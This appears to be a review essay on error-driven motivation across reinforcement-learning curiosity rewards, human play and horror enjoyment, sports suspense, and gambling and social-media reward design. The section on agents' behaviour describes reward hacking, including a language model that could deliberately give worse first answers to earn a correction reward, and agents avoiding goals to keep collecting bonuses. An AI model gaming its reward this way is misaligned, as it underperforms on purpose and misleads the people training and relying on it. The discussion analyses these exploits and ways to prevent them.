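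Comparing each error with the last one from the same puzzle solves this. When the agent returns to a puzzle it has forgotten, its error has risen, so it loses reward before it can gain any by relearning. Oudeyer and colleagues reduced the forgetting itself by giving each region its own predictor, so practice in one region did not affect the predictor for another.

Some systems are designed to practise skills they are forgetting. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for points, push a cube, pick it up and place it, and stack two cubes. The robot tested itself in about a tenth of its episodes and measured its progress on each skill as its recent success rate minus its earlier one. It sometimes picked a skill to practise at random, but mostly chose in proportion to the *absolute* value of this progress. If one skill had improved by 0.1, another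 had worsened by 0.3 and the rest had not changed, the worsening skill would get three-quarters of the non-random practice.

In one run, the robot lost some of its ability to pick up and place the cube after about 80,000 episodes. This raised its absolute progress on that skill, so it practised the skill more. Colas and colleagues could not trigger forgetting on demand, so they also tested the method by shifting the robot's perception of one cube. Robots that chose skills by absolute progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for robots that chose at random.

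Absolute progress would be even easier to exploit as a reward than a rule that ignores rises in error, because the agent would be rewarded for forgetting as well as relearning. But Colas and colleagues used it only to choose what to practise. The part of the system that moved the arm was rewarded for reaching goals, so it had no incentive to get worse. A cycle of forgetting and relearning could still arise without an incentive if practising each skill kept erasing another, which would keep absolute progress high. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that a single network for all skills is prone to forgetting, but in their experiments the robots recovered from it.

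Another solution is to reward only new records. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extend potentials to cover everything an agent has experienced so far, not just its present state. They prove that if such a potential has an upper limit and never falls, the extra reward eventually can't make the agent choose a plan that is more than slightly worse at the real task. The limit ensures that, after some point, the potential can rise only by a negligible amount.

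Prediction error doesn't meet these conditions, because it can go up as well as down. Lidayan and colleagues therefore suggest using the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The agent would then gain nothing extra by forgetting and relearning, because that would not set a new record. The examples have to be fixed because, if the agent could set records on whatever it was observing, a single visit to the dark room would give it a perfect score and leave it nothing more to gain from learning.

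One test of a record-based reward, using distance instead of prediction error, was in MountainCar, where the car must build momentum on one side of a valley to reach a goal on the other. A bonus for the car's current distance from the bottom helped at first, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Turning this bonus into an ordinary potential removed the exploit but did not help the agent learn. A potential based on the greatest distance so far also removed the exploit, and the agent reached the goal sooner than it did without a bonus.

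### What trained agents have done

There is little evidence that trained agents create errors in order to reduce them. The bicycle agent is the clearest example of the general pattern, but it increased its distance from a goal, not its prediction error. The agent that kept driving in and out of the maze in *Bank Heist* created unpredictable events, but it was rewarded for the errors themselves, so it had no need to reduce them.

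Lidayan and colleagues report a similar cycle in a task with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. They added a bonus for variety in the agent's last ten pulls. The agent found the right lever but kept leaving it to pull others, because repeating the right choice reduced the bonus. It was restoring variety that its own success had reduced, though again this was not prediction error.

The closest case comes from *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which describes training in which a language model answers a question, faces a challenge to its answer and then gives a final answer. The model gets a reward for correcting a flawed first answer, so it could increase its reward by making its first answer worse. The paper states that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase", so the researchers checked for it in the reported runs. First answers became more accurate in every version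 of the training, including the one without this reward, so the check shows only that the exploit did not visibly damage them.

None of these agents raised its own prediction error to earn a reward for lowering it. The experiments on learning progress in the previous section were not designed to test for this, and many of them penalized rises in error. To discover the exploit, an agent would also have to connect an action that earned nothing with a later reward, and nobody knows how readily a learning agent would do that.

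### When making errors pays

An agent gains from creating errors only if its reward leaves out at least part of the resulting increase in error. Information gain ignores such increases entirely, because the divergence between old and new beliefs is never negative. Suppose an agent can toss a coin under a cup and then lift the cup to look. The toss makes the agent less certain but doesn't lower its reward, and looking adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. An agent with no other preferences could repeat this forever. If the reward were instead the fall in the agent's uncertainty, the toss would subtract 0.69 nats and the full cycle would add nothing. People also hide things in order to find them. The next section is about whether similar motives explain human play.

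Even if the reward penalises the rises in error that it measures, an agent with some control over its own learning may be able to cause rises that go unmeasured. It could choose lessons that overwrite one another, as with the two puzzles, or give a poor first answer to a question it could have answered well. A designer can prevent this by regularly testing old skills, including those the agent has stopped practising, and penalising any decline.

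The agent must also be unable to reset the measure through its choices. The button yielded reward only because the program treated each new pattern as a situation with no past. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed examples from time to time so that the agent doesn't stagnate, but never during an episode. Even then, if the replacements come from the agent's recent experience, the agent may be able to fill the next set with things it has deliberately left unlearned.

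## Why do people seek out fear, suspense and play?

In hide-and-seek, one child creates uncertainty so that another can remove it. *Play in Predictive Minds* (Andersen, Kiverstein and colleagues, 2022) argues that most play works like this. It defines play as deliberately finding or creating surprises in order to resolve them, when free of more pressing demands. Play is fun, the paper argues, because the player removes a lot of prediction error faster than expected.

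In *A nice surprise*, Clark (2017) explains why defenders of predictive processing need a theory like this. Fixed expectations of food and warmth may stop an agent from starving in a dark room, but Clark describes two further traps. In the "Boredom Trap", the agent feeds itself but otherwise seeks only what it already expects. In the "Merely Modest Exploration Trap", it explores only as much as is useful, whereas people have built traditions of art and entertainment around surprise.

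### Chasing a falling error

Miller, White and Scrivner (2024), in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, apply the same idea to horror films. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. The brain tracks how fast its prediction errors are falling, as well as how large they are.
2. It compares this rate with the rate it expected. Doing better than expected feels good, and doing worse feels frustrating.
3. The feeling changes the precision of the current plan. A newcomer to a city who stumbles on a quick route to work becomes more confident in that route and more likely to take it again.
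4. Error can fall quickly only where there is plenty of it and the person is able to remove it. People are therefore drawn to things at the edge of their abilities.

Horror films supply this kind of error in concentrated form. The viewer doesn't know who will die next or when the killer will strike, but familiar conventions keep the uncertainty manageable. Viewers also adjust the difficulty by reading reviews, turning down the lights or watching through their fingers.

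The comparison in step 2 makes it hard to explain why a good game stays fun. Suppose someone expects to clear up 30% of their confusion about a puzzle in the first minute and clears up 50%. They should enjoy it. But after a few similar puzzles they will expect 50%, and the pleasure should disappear. A person with accurate expectations does no better than expected on average, so they can't look forward to doing better. Defenders could say that the brain compares its progress with a baseline from ordinary life, where people seldom learn so quickly. That would explain why the fun lasts, but it would add a quantity that nobody has measured.

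Clark cites evidence from infants. Kidd and colleagues (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-olds sequences of events and calculated each event's surprisal. The infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very high or very low. This shows a preference for medium surprisal, which isn't quite the same as a preference for falling error.

### The haunted-house study

Marc Malmdorf Andersen, who helped write the theory of play, also led the best-known field study of enjoyable fear, *Playing With Fear* (2020). His team fitted heart-rate monitors to 110 visitors, aged 12 to 57, at a commercial haunted house in Denmark. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*, the attraction had nearly 50 rooms, and the researchers watched visitors through closed-circuit cameras.

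*Not too scary, not too tame* (Warren, 2020) describes how visitors, after leaving, rated the fear and enjoyment they had felt at three "jump scares". In one of these, a man wearing a pig's head chased them with a chainsaw. Enjoyment rose with fear up to about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, and then tended to fall.

Visitors' reported fear increased linearly with the size of long-term swings in their heart rate. Enjoyment had an inverted-U relationship with heart-rate fluctuations over a few seconds, and was highest among visitors with a moderate amount of fluctuation.

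Both curves fit the predictive account, but they also fit a much simpler theory that people like a medium amount of arousal. The researchers did not measure what visitors predicted or how quickly their errors fell. Warren lists several possible reasons why enjoyment drops at high levels of fear: people may feel overwhelmed, forget that they are safe, or dislike the physical symptoms. Only an experiment that varied these separately could distinguish between them.

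An earlier haunted-house experiment makes a single "sweet spot" of fear look less likely. The Psychologist reports that one group of visitors tried to maximise their fear and another tried to minimise it. The first group felt much more afraid, yet both were equally satisfied. The two groups might have been on opposite sides of the same sweet spot, but it is at least as plausible that people can enjoy a haunted house in different ways.

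Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024), in *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes*, had 558 people rate ten short clips. More frightening clips were more enjoyable, but the researchers fitted only straight lines, so they could not have detected a downturn. The clips were also fairly mild. Paranormal films, the scariest and most enjoyable type, averaged only 3.8 out of 5 for fear. The study therefore doesn't contradict the inverted U.

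The study does raise a different difficulty, because people enjoyed the frightening clips more even though each clip lasted only 20 to 30 seconds, which leaves little time to build up uncertainty and then resolve it. Disgust also predicted lower enjoyment across the whole study. Monster clips and killer clips had the same average fear rating (2.57), but the killer clips were more disgusting and less enjoyable. This comparison is only suggestive because there were two clips of each type.

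*Physiological Responses to a Haunted-House Threat Experience*, a preregistered study of 156 adults, measured sweating during a 30-minute visit. Unexpected attacks produced more short bursts of arousal, as a theory based on prediction would suggest, but this result concerns arousal, not enjoyment. None of these studies repeats the Danish one, so the evidence for the inverted U still comes mainly from one sample of 110 people.

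### Suspense and surprise in a match

Sport is easier to analyse than horror because we can calculate what a spectator should believe. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, define both feelings in terms of changing beliefs. Let p be the probability that a spectator gives to a home win. For a match with two possible results, their standard definitions are, apart from a constant factor,

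suspense = √E[(next p − current p)²]

surprise = |current p − previous p|.

Suspense depends on how much the spectator's belief is about to change, and surprise depends on how much it has just changed. This kind of surprise is closer to information gain than to surprisal. A spectacular goal in the last minute of a 5–0 match may be very improbable, but it doesn't change anyone's belief about who will win.

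Suppose two equal teams play a best-of-three series, and let p be the probability that one of them wins it. At the start, p is 0.5. The first game moves it to 0.75 or 0.25, which gives 0.25 of suspense before the game and 0.25 of surprise after it. The second game either settles the series or returns p to 0.5, a change of 0.25 either way. Half the time there is a deciding game, which moves p by 0.5. The expected total is 0.25 + 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 for both suspense and surprise. If a friend announces the winner instead, p moves only once, by 0.5.

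| How the spectator learns the result | Expected suspense | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| A friend announces the winner | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-three series | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The most suspenseful three steps possible | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Ely and colleagues explain the differences with a "budget of variance". If the result is known by the end, the expected squared changes in p always add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here. Because the suspense at each step is the square root of the expected squared change, total suspense is higher when the variance is spread over several steps. A single step gives √0.25 = 0.5, while three equal steps give 3 × √(0.25/3) = 0.87.

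To achieve this maximum, p must first go to 79% or 21%, then to 91% or 9%, and finally to certainty. The side that is ahead usually gets further ahead, since the chance of a reversal is only 15% at the second step and 9% at the third, but the later reversal is bigger. Ely and colleagues compare this pattern to a mystery novel, in which plot twists become rarer and more dramatic. The schedule that maximises *surprise* over three steps is the one that a best-of-three series between equals produces.

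A longer series is not always better, because it favours the stronger team and makes the result easier to predict. The best length is five games if that team wins 70% of single games, and 23 if it wins 60%.

The example also shows that information gain can't be the whole explanation. Learning who won provides an average of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, whether the spectator watches every game or reads the score. An agent rewarded only for information about the winner would have no reason to watch, and if it discounted later rewards, it would prefer to read the score. People who avoid hearing the score must value how their uncertainty is resolved, or something else about the game, such as the skill of the players.

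Experiments support the definition of suspense. In *The critical moment is coming* (2019), participants saw identical sequences of cards in a game based on Blackjack but had different information about the rules. The variance of their future beliefs predicted their reported suspense better than several alternatives did, including measures of their current uncertainty. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) also found that the definition explained people's ratings. The prospect of finding out creates much more suspense than uncertainty that will last for hours.

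Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019), in *Unscripted drama*, tested whether suspense and surprise affect what people choose to watch, using almost 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League football. Both helped explain the size of the audience. So did "shock", the difference between the current probabilities of the match result and those before the match, which suggests that viewers also remember what they originally expected.

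Suspense isn't always pleasant, though. Ely and colleagues note that someone waiting for the outcome of an operation is in no mood for entertainment, even though their beliefs are about to change a great deal. The formula would give this person a high score. The theory of play handles this case by requiring freedom from pressing demands, but then that condition, not error reduction, separates fun from dread.

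### Arousal, mastery, practice and company

A much older idea is that people enjoy arousal itself. *High g-Force Rollercoaster Rides Induce Sinus Tachycardia but No Cardiac Arrhythmias in Healthy Children* recorded the heart rates of 20 children aged 11 to 15. They averaged 81 beats per minute at rest, 126 in the few minutes before a ride and 158 during it. Much of the increase came before the ride began, so expectation plays a large part in the arousal. But exams can also make the heart race, and few people seek them out for pleasure. Kiss and colleagues found that disgust reduced enjoyment without affecting excitement, and that people who generally seek strong sensations did not clearly enjoy the clips more. Arousal seems to be part of the experience but not to explain why the experience is pleasant.

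Another possibility is that people enjoy having coped. Discover Magazine's *The Science of Recreational Fear* suggests that viewers who reach the end of a horror film without hiding may feel a sense of mastery. This fits the finding that the visitors who tried to keep their fear down were just as satisfied as the thrill-seekers. Mastery is hard to separate from error reduction, because learning to cope with something usually involves learning to predict it. Some video games are awkward cases for both explanations. Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering uncertainty*, point out that theories based on achievement do not easily explain the appeal of "idle" games, which demand very little of the player, or of "Soulslike" games, which are extremely hard. They think predictive processing can explain the appeal of both kinds of game. A direct test would let people win repeatedly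 at a game they could already predict perfectly. If they enjoy mastery itself, they should keep playing for longer than the predictive account implies.

The practice theory holds that frightening fiction prepares people for real danger. It mostly concerns why the taste for fear evolved, while the predictive account concerns how the taste works, so both could be true. The practice theory also explains why horror is full of teeth and claws. The rate of error reduction alone does not explain this, because other subjects could reduce error just as quickly. Miller and colleagues point out that a chainsaw is a poor weapon for killing a group of teenagers, since it is heavy, loud and can run out of fuel. They think it frightens us because it has teeth and roars, as predators do.

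Children have the most to learn about danger, and *The psychology of scary fun* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the vast majority of them enjoy activities that are both scary and fun. The evidence that practising with fear helps people is weaker. Miller and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had seen more horror films reported more psychological resilience early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but resilient people may simply be more willing to watch horror films. *Study suggests the paradoxical enjoyment of horror media serves an evolutionary function* (PsyPost, 2021) quotes a researcher behind a survey on the theory, who admits that little is known about such benefits.

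People also go to haunted houses with friends. *The benefits of frightening activities depend on what you do afterward* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people felt more connected after a frightening activity together. In the study of 156 adults, those with friends had higher general arousal, so company may make the fear stronger. Bonding could explain much of why people visit haunted houses, but not why some people watch horror films alone.

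### Poems, repeated rides and fear without an ending

Someone who rereads a favourite poem already knows every word, so the ending holds no suspense or surprise as Ely and colleagues define them. Their account still allows for the reader's enjoyment, because it treats the release of information as one component of entertainment, alongside others such as elegant prose.

The predictive account offers two possible explanations for why someone enjoys rereading a poem. The reader may notice something new each time, in which case they should lose interest once they stop noticing new things. Or they may enjoy the poem because it matches their predictions so well. Miller and colleagues do say that people are drawn to both the familiar and the surprising. But if low and falling prediction error can both be pleasant, the theory needs a rule for when each applies, or it will fit any taste.

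There is some evidence that knowing the ending doesn't make a story less enjoyable. In a 2011 study by Christenfeld and Leavitt, readers preferred stories that had been spoiled. Ely and colleagues are sceptical because the effect appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when it was part of the text, so readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

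Repeated rollercoaster rides, which Sun and Firestone also raised against predictive processing, are slightly easier to explain. A rider may know the track perfectly and still be unsure how their stomach will react on the next drop. Miller and colleagues argue that frightening entertainment teaches people about their own reactions, for example that anxiety peaks and then fades, or that slow breathing helps. As these reactions become predictable, people attend to them less. The thrill should therefore fade with repetition, and faster on an identical ride than on a new one. Researchers could test this by asking riders to rate their enjoyment over ten trips on the same rollercoaster.

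Fear that is never resolved is the hardest case for Miller and colleagues' account to explain. *The Blair Witch Project* has no clear threat and no resolution. They say that it suits experienced fans who need more of a challenge, but their account implies that a challenge nobody can complete should be frustrating. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies*, a review of research on horror, describes an early experiment that compared endings. Viewers liked suspenseful programmes more when the ending resolved the story, as the account predicts. But they also liked suspenseful programmes that were left unresolved, though the effect was smaller, so resolution isn't necessary for people to enjoy suspense.

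Some fear lasts after the film ends. The same review describes 530 papers that students wrote about their experiences with horror films. About 46% reported disturbed sleep afterwards and 75% reported anxiety. These students were describing films that had affected them, so the figures don't apply to ordinary viewing. They do show that a film can leave people with prediction errors they can't get rid of.

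Miller and colleagues add that some people who have lived through violence seek out violent material. They suggest that these viewers may be confirming their expectation that the world is a terrible place, which could become a vicious circle. This may be right, but it reverses the original explanation, in which people watch horror to encounter prediction errors and remove them. These viewers would be watching because the material produces no errors. This brings back Sims's triviality problem, because one explanation or the other can account for anyone who watches horror.

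### Does play build skill or waste effort?

If play creates errors to remove them, it resembles the cycles of damage and repair in the previous section. Miller, quoted in Big Think, says the difference is that people chase falling errors "because they improve your ability to predict the system". That is a good reason to play when the system is worth predicting. But experienced horror fans learn to expect a monster in the mirror when a character closes a medicine cabinet, and although this is learning progress, it has little use beyond watching horror films.

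Clark thinks no purely informational goal can rule out this kind of waste. Someone who wanted steadily falling errors could spend a lifetime in a dark room solving easy puzzles set by a computer, like the agent with an unlimited supply of them. Someone who wanted ever more successful predictions could keep arranging coloured tiles into larger patterns and learning the patterns.

He believes people mostly escape because of the culture around them. Musicians, mathematicians and game designers keep producing new things to learn, and practices such as peer review push people to continue when they might otherwise settle. He had earlier asked, in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, whether desires for play and novelty are disguised predictions or need a separate account in terms of value. He later explained these desires mostly by bodily needs and cultural history, and much less by a drive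 to minimise error.

However, culture does not reliably protect people. The society that produces string quartets also produces the computer with the endless puzzles, whose makers may profit from keeping people in the room. Clark mentions addiction as close to the trap he describes. To find out whether a particular game builds skill, researchers have to test players outside the game. For horror, they could randomly assign people to watch frightening films or comedies for a month, then compare how well each group copes with an unrelated source of stress.

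## How do gambling and variable rewards exploit error-driven motivation?

A slot machine produces prediction errors for as long as someone plays it, and people keep playing even though the odds are against them. In this respect it resembles a noisy TV that sometimes pays out. But it produces two kinds of error, and people often confuse them when they argue about gambling.

On a slot machine, sensory prediction error concerns which symbols appear on the reels, and reward prediction error concerns how much the player gets compared with what they expected. The artificial agents that got stuck at noisy TVs were rewarded for sensory errors, whereas research on gambling is mostly about reward errors.

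### Errors that learning cannot remove

The usual rule for learning from reward prediction error is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where the value is the payout the player expects, the bracket is the reward prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose a machine pays 1 with a probability of 0.5. If the player starts with a value of 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the first win produces an error of 1 and raises the value to 0.1. Over many plays the value approaches 0.5. After that, every win produces an error of about +0.5 and every loss an error of about −0.5. These errors don't shrink with further play, even though the player has nothing left to learn about the machine.

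These errors don't explain gambling by themselves, because they average to zero. If each play costs 0.55, a player using the same rule learns that each play loses 0.05 on average, and should stop. One possible explanation for continuing is that players learn more from wins than from losses. If α is twice as large for positive errors as for negative ones, the learned value settles at 2/3, so a play seems worth more than it costs. Other possible explanations are that players find uncertainty attractive in itself, or that the machine's design makes it hard to notice how often they lose.

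### What dopamine neurons do when a reward is uncertain

The idea that uncertainty is attractive in itself comes largely from an experiment by Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), who recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning. Two monkeys learned that different pictures signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice two seconds later. The neurons fired a brief burst when juice arrived, and the less likely the juice was, the larger the burst. When the monkeys expected juice and got none, firing fell. These responses match reward prediction error, and the bursts continued after thousands of trials.

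Average firing also rose gradually while the monkeys waited, until the moment when juice might arrive. The rise was greatest when the chance of juice was 50% and absent at 0 and 100%. At 50%, 29% of the 188 neurons showed a significant increase, compared with 9% when juice was certain.

The experiment also separated the two kinds of error. One picture preceded a second, neutral picture at random half the time, but the neurons did not respond to either picture. So the signal depended on uncertainty about reward.

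Fiorillo and colleagues suggest that the gradual rise in dopamine makes gambling rewarding in its own right. In nature, they argue, uncertainty about a reward usually means that an animal hasn't yet found out what predicts it, so an attraction to uncertainty would help the animal learn. The attraction persists in a casino, even though there is nothing useful to learn there.

In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) think the gradual rise is a side effect of averaging across trials. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so their firing can rise a lot but can't fall much. Positive errors raised it by about 270%, while negative errors lowered it by only about 55%. If negative errors show up at a sixth of their true size, the average error for the 50% picture looks like (0.5 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 0.5/6) ≈ 0.21, when it is really 0. Their learning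 rule also passes each error back to slightly earlier moments in later trials, so the average slopes upwards towards the time of the juice, even though no single trial does.

They support this with experiments that left a gap between the picture and the juice. The gap should make the monkey at least as uncertain, but the rise was small or absent.

Their other objection applies even if the rise is real. An animal choosing between two options has to compare them before the waiting begins. The neurons' response to each picture reflects the average amount of juice that picture predicts and does not include the later rise. A guaranteed reward and a gamble with the same average should therefore look equally good when the animal chooses.

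Niv and colleagues assume that the brain corrects for the lopsided signal when it learns. If so, the distortion can't explain gambling by making uncertain rewards seem more valuable than they are. Their reading of the monkey data supports this assumption, because the response to the pictures rose roughly in line with the true probability of reward. If the brain had learned from the errors as they appear in the recordings, it would have valued the 50% picture at 6/7, or 0.86, and the other two uncertain pictures at 0.67 and 0.95.

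The dispute continued in 2008, when the original team again described the rise as a signal of risk in *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*. Some evidence also comes from people with gambling disorder. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports an inverted-U relationship between their dopamine release and how often they chose the better decks in a card game. But the finding comes from comparing people who played differently, so it can't show that uncertainty caused the dopamine release or that dopamine made anyone keep playing.

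### Rare wins and unpredictable wins

Slot machines pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, in which a reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses. According to *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design*, B. F. Skinner was writing by the 1950s that casino owners had long known how well such schedules keep people playing.

Animals and people also tend to persist longer after rewards stop if the rewards were intermittent. James et al. (2016), in *Why are Some Games Addictive?*, found this effect by varying how often people won on a simulated slot machine and how long they waited between plays.

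A perfectly rational player would show the same effect. Suppose a player starts out thinking it equally likely that a machine still works or has permanently stopped paying. If a working machine pays half the time, the player needs to see five losses in a row before the odds are at least 20 to 1 that it has stopped. If it pays one time in ten, the player needs to see 29. Rare rewards therefore make it harder to tell whether the machine still works, which is the same problem as telling an unsolved puzzle from a noisy TV.

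Rare wins cause persistence, but that doesn't show that unpredictable wins do, since a machine that paid on exactly every tenth play would also pay rarely. To isolate the effect of unpredictability, researchers have to compare fixed and variable schedules with the same average payout. Fiorillo and colleagues cite research in which animals preferred the variable schedules, which is the best support here for an effect of unpredictability itself.

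### Near-misses

A near-miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as two matching symbols and a third that just fails to match. The psychologist Luke Clark and colleagues (2009) studied near-misses with a simplified slot machine in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*. People found near-misses less pleasant than other losses, yet near-misses made them want to play more. Near-misses also activated parts of the striatum and insula, two brain regions that responded to winning money.

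The update rule gives one possible explanation for how near-misses could encourage players. Suppose a machine has three reels with ten equally likely symbols each, and pays 1 if all three match. The chance of winning is 0.01 before the spin and rises to 0.10 if the first two reels match. If the third then fails to match, the player has had an error of +0.09 followed by one of −0.10. If the first two reels differ, there is a single error of −0.01. The errors add up to −0.01 in both cases, so an accurate learner would treat the two losses alike. A player who gave more weight to the rise than to the fall would find the near-miss encouraging, even though it ended in disappointment.

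That can't be the full explanation, because near-misses increased the desire to play only when people had arranged the gamble themselves. In darts, landing close to the bullseye is evidence of skill, and people who choose their own symbol on a slot machine may interpret a near-miss the same way. But *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, a large preregistered experiment, tested whether an illusion of control was involved and found no support for its hypotheses. It confirmed that near-misses increase the urge to gamble, but they did not affect how much people then gambled.

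Near-misses seem to affect pigeons and people differently. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes experiments in which pigeons chose between two alternatives with equal numbers of wins and losses. The pigeons tended to avoid the one with near-misses, whereas people prefer it. One suggestion is that losses that looked like wins made the sight of a win less valuable to the pigeons. A near-miss may motivate people only if they believe they are getting closer to winning.

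### Losses disguised as wins

Modern slot machines let players bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2017) gives the example of someone who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win.

This makes winning seem far more common. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) quotes a simulation of a game called Moneystorm, with 5,000 spins for each way of betting. The last three columns assume a bet of one credit per line.

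| Lines played | Spins that paid something (%) | Credits bet | Credits returned | Credits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 5,000 | 4,525 | 475 |
| 20 | 47.9 | 100,000 | 90,504 | 9,496 |

Both players get back 90.5% of what they bet. The one who plays 20 lines sees a payout three times as often and loses money 20 times as fast.

Whether a disguised loss feels like good news depends on what the player is learning to predict. A 20-credit bet returns 18.1 credits on average, so a player who predicts credits and gets 15 back has a reward prediction error of −3.1. A player who predicts only whether the machine pays expects a payout 47.9% of the time. If any payout counts as 1 and none as 0, the same outcome gives that player an error of +0.52.

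Novices' physical reactions suggest that they do something like the second. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* (2018) describes a 2010 study in which Dixon and colleagues measured changes in novices' sweating. Disguised losses and real wins produced equal responses, both larger than the responses to ordinary losses. A preprint, *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward-positivity event-related potential*, reports a test of 32 people in which disguised losses also evoked a brain response that some researchers attribute to positive reward prediction error.

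In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) changed the disguise by playing a negative sound after disguised losses as well as ordinary ones. Players then treated disguised losses more like losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin. This shows that the sounds affect how people respond to an outcome. Showing that the sounds also keep people gambling would require a longer experiment in which players could leave whenever they liked.

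### A false sense of progress

Predictive processing suggests why these disguises might matter. *The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being* (Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein, 2021) applies to well-being the idea that falling prediction error feels good, which is also behind Miller's account of horror films. *Embodying addiction*, by the same three philosophers, treats addiction as a result of learning that goes wrong. If people use the feeling of falling error as a sign that they are getting better at something, they will be drawn to anything that produces the feeling, whether or not they are improving.

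Slot machines create and resolve uncertainty quickly. In Moneystorm, finding out whether a spin pays gives an average of 0.62 bits of information with one line and 1.00 bit with 20. But as with the coin under the cup, each spin restores the uncertainty that the last one removed, and the player never gets better at predicting the next result. Deterding and colleagues think people enjoy reducing uncertainty *faster than expected*, but a player with accurate expectations can't keep doing that on a slot machine.

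The theory therefore works only if players misread what is happening. Near-misses could feel like getting closer to a win, and disguised losses like small successes. This is plausible, but the experiments above measured urges, pauses and bodily responses, not whether players felt they were making progress.

In *Heads, I win*, Arstila, Tuominen and Uusitalo (2023) note that little work on problem gambling uses predictive processing. They prefer to explain gambling by gamblers' various prior beliefs, which they argue make the behaviour rational from the gamblers' own point of view.

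For example, suppose a bet doubles the stake with a probability of 0.48. A gambler starts out believing the probability is 0.55, as firmly as if that estimate came from 1,000 previous bets. It will take about 2,500 real bets to bring the estimate down to 0.5, where the bet no longer looks profitable. By then the gambler will have lost about 100 times the stake.

An expectation formed by an early big win may be even harder to correct. *Nonhuman gamblers* describes a model by Redish and colleagues in which a learner treats a run of losses as a new situation, so the losses don't lower the earlier expectation. The review also cites doubts about how much early big wins matter.

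Fiorillo and colleagues object that most gamblers know the odds are against them and expect to keep losing. False beliefs about the odds can't explain why these people play. A defender could attribute other beliefs to them, perhaps about luck or what they deserve, but researchers would have to measure those beliefs separately from the gambling. Otherwise they could make any bet look rational by choosing a suitable prior, which is Sims's triviality problem again.

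### Wanting, habit and escape

Zack, St George and Clark (2020) emphasise uncertainty as what separates activities that may be addictive, such as gambling, from pleasures that presumably aren't, such as a warm bath. On their account, repeated uncertain rewards make the dopamine system more sensitive, so the sights and sounds of gambling provoke stronger "wanting" even if the person doesn't enjoy gambling more. This fits near-misses well, since people dislike them but still want to play. The account doesn't require gamblers to feel they are making progress or to hold false beliefs about the odds.

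It is less clear how closely gambling resembles a drug. *Disordered gambling* (2014) discusses an earlier model by Redish in which drugs stimulate dopamine directly, so learning never cancels the response. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, a drug that always produced a positive error of at least 0.2 would keep rising in value by at least 0.02 per use, without limit. A slot machine produces negative errors as well as positive ones, so its value stops rising. Zack and colleagues therefore need sensitisation to explain the growth that these errors do not produce.

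*Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) concludes that unpredictable wins may hinder habits rather than strengthen them. Habits form faster when rewards depend on elapsed time than when they depend on the number of responses, as they do in a slot machine. Predictable outcomes may also help habits form, because people can stop paying attention. The paper suggests that gamblers could still form habits around the excitement of betting or the relief from distress, since these come with every bet.

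According to the escape account, people gamble mainly for relief. Some players become so absorbed in a machine that they forget everything else, a state that researchers call "dark flow". For players who want this state, frequent small payouts may hold attention better than rare large ones. Which players become most absorbed also matters commercially. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (2021) quotes an estimate that problem gamblers provide about 24% of the revenue from government-sponsored gambling in Ontario, and a larger share of the revenue from electronic machines.

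These accounts could all be true of different gamblers, or of one gambler at different times. But they lead to different predictions about a machine that kept its average payout and its sounds but returned almost the same amount on every spin. Wanting that depends on uncertainty should fade, while people who play from habit or to escape might carry on.

### Are social-media feeds like slot machines?

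Product designers have openly borrowed the comparison. *Variable Rewards*, an article on the product-design website Nir and Far, recommends unpredictable rewards as a way to build habits and offers a theory of why they should work. The best data, however, come from studies of posting.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. On Instagram, people waited about 18%, or roughly eight hours, less between posts when their recent rate of likes was high. In an experiment, 176 people could post memes for 25 minutes. Each post received a random number of likes, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

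This is good evidence that likes affect posting, but it doesn't show that their unpredictability does. Only the average number of likes differed between the two halves; the range was equally wide in both. Relative to each half's average, likes were less predictable in the half where people posted more slowly.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of when 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best model combined learning from likes with a habit of posting at the usual rate. The study found little sign that people learned more from getting extra likes than from getting too few, a bias that could make a losing gambling machine attractive.

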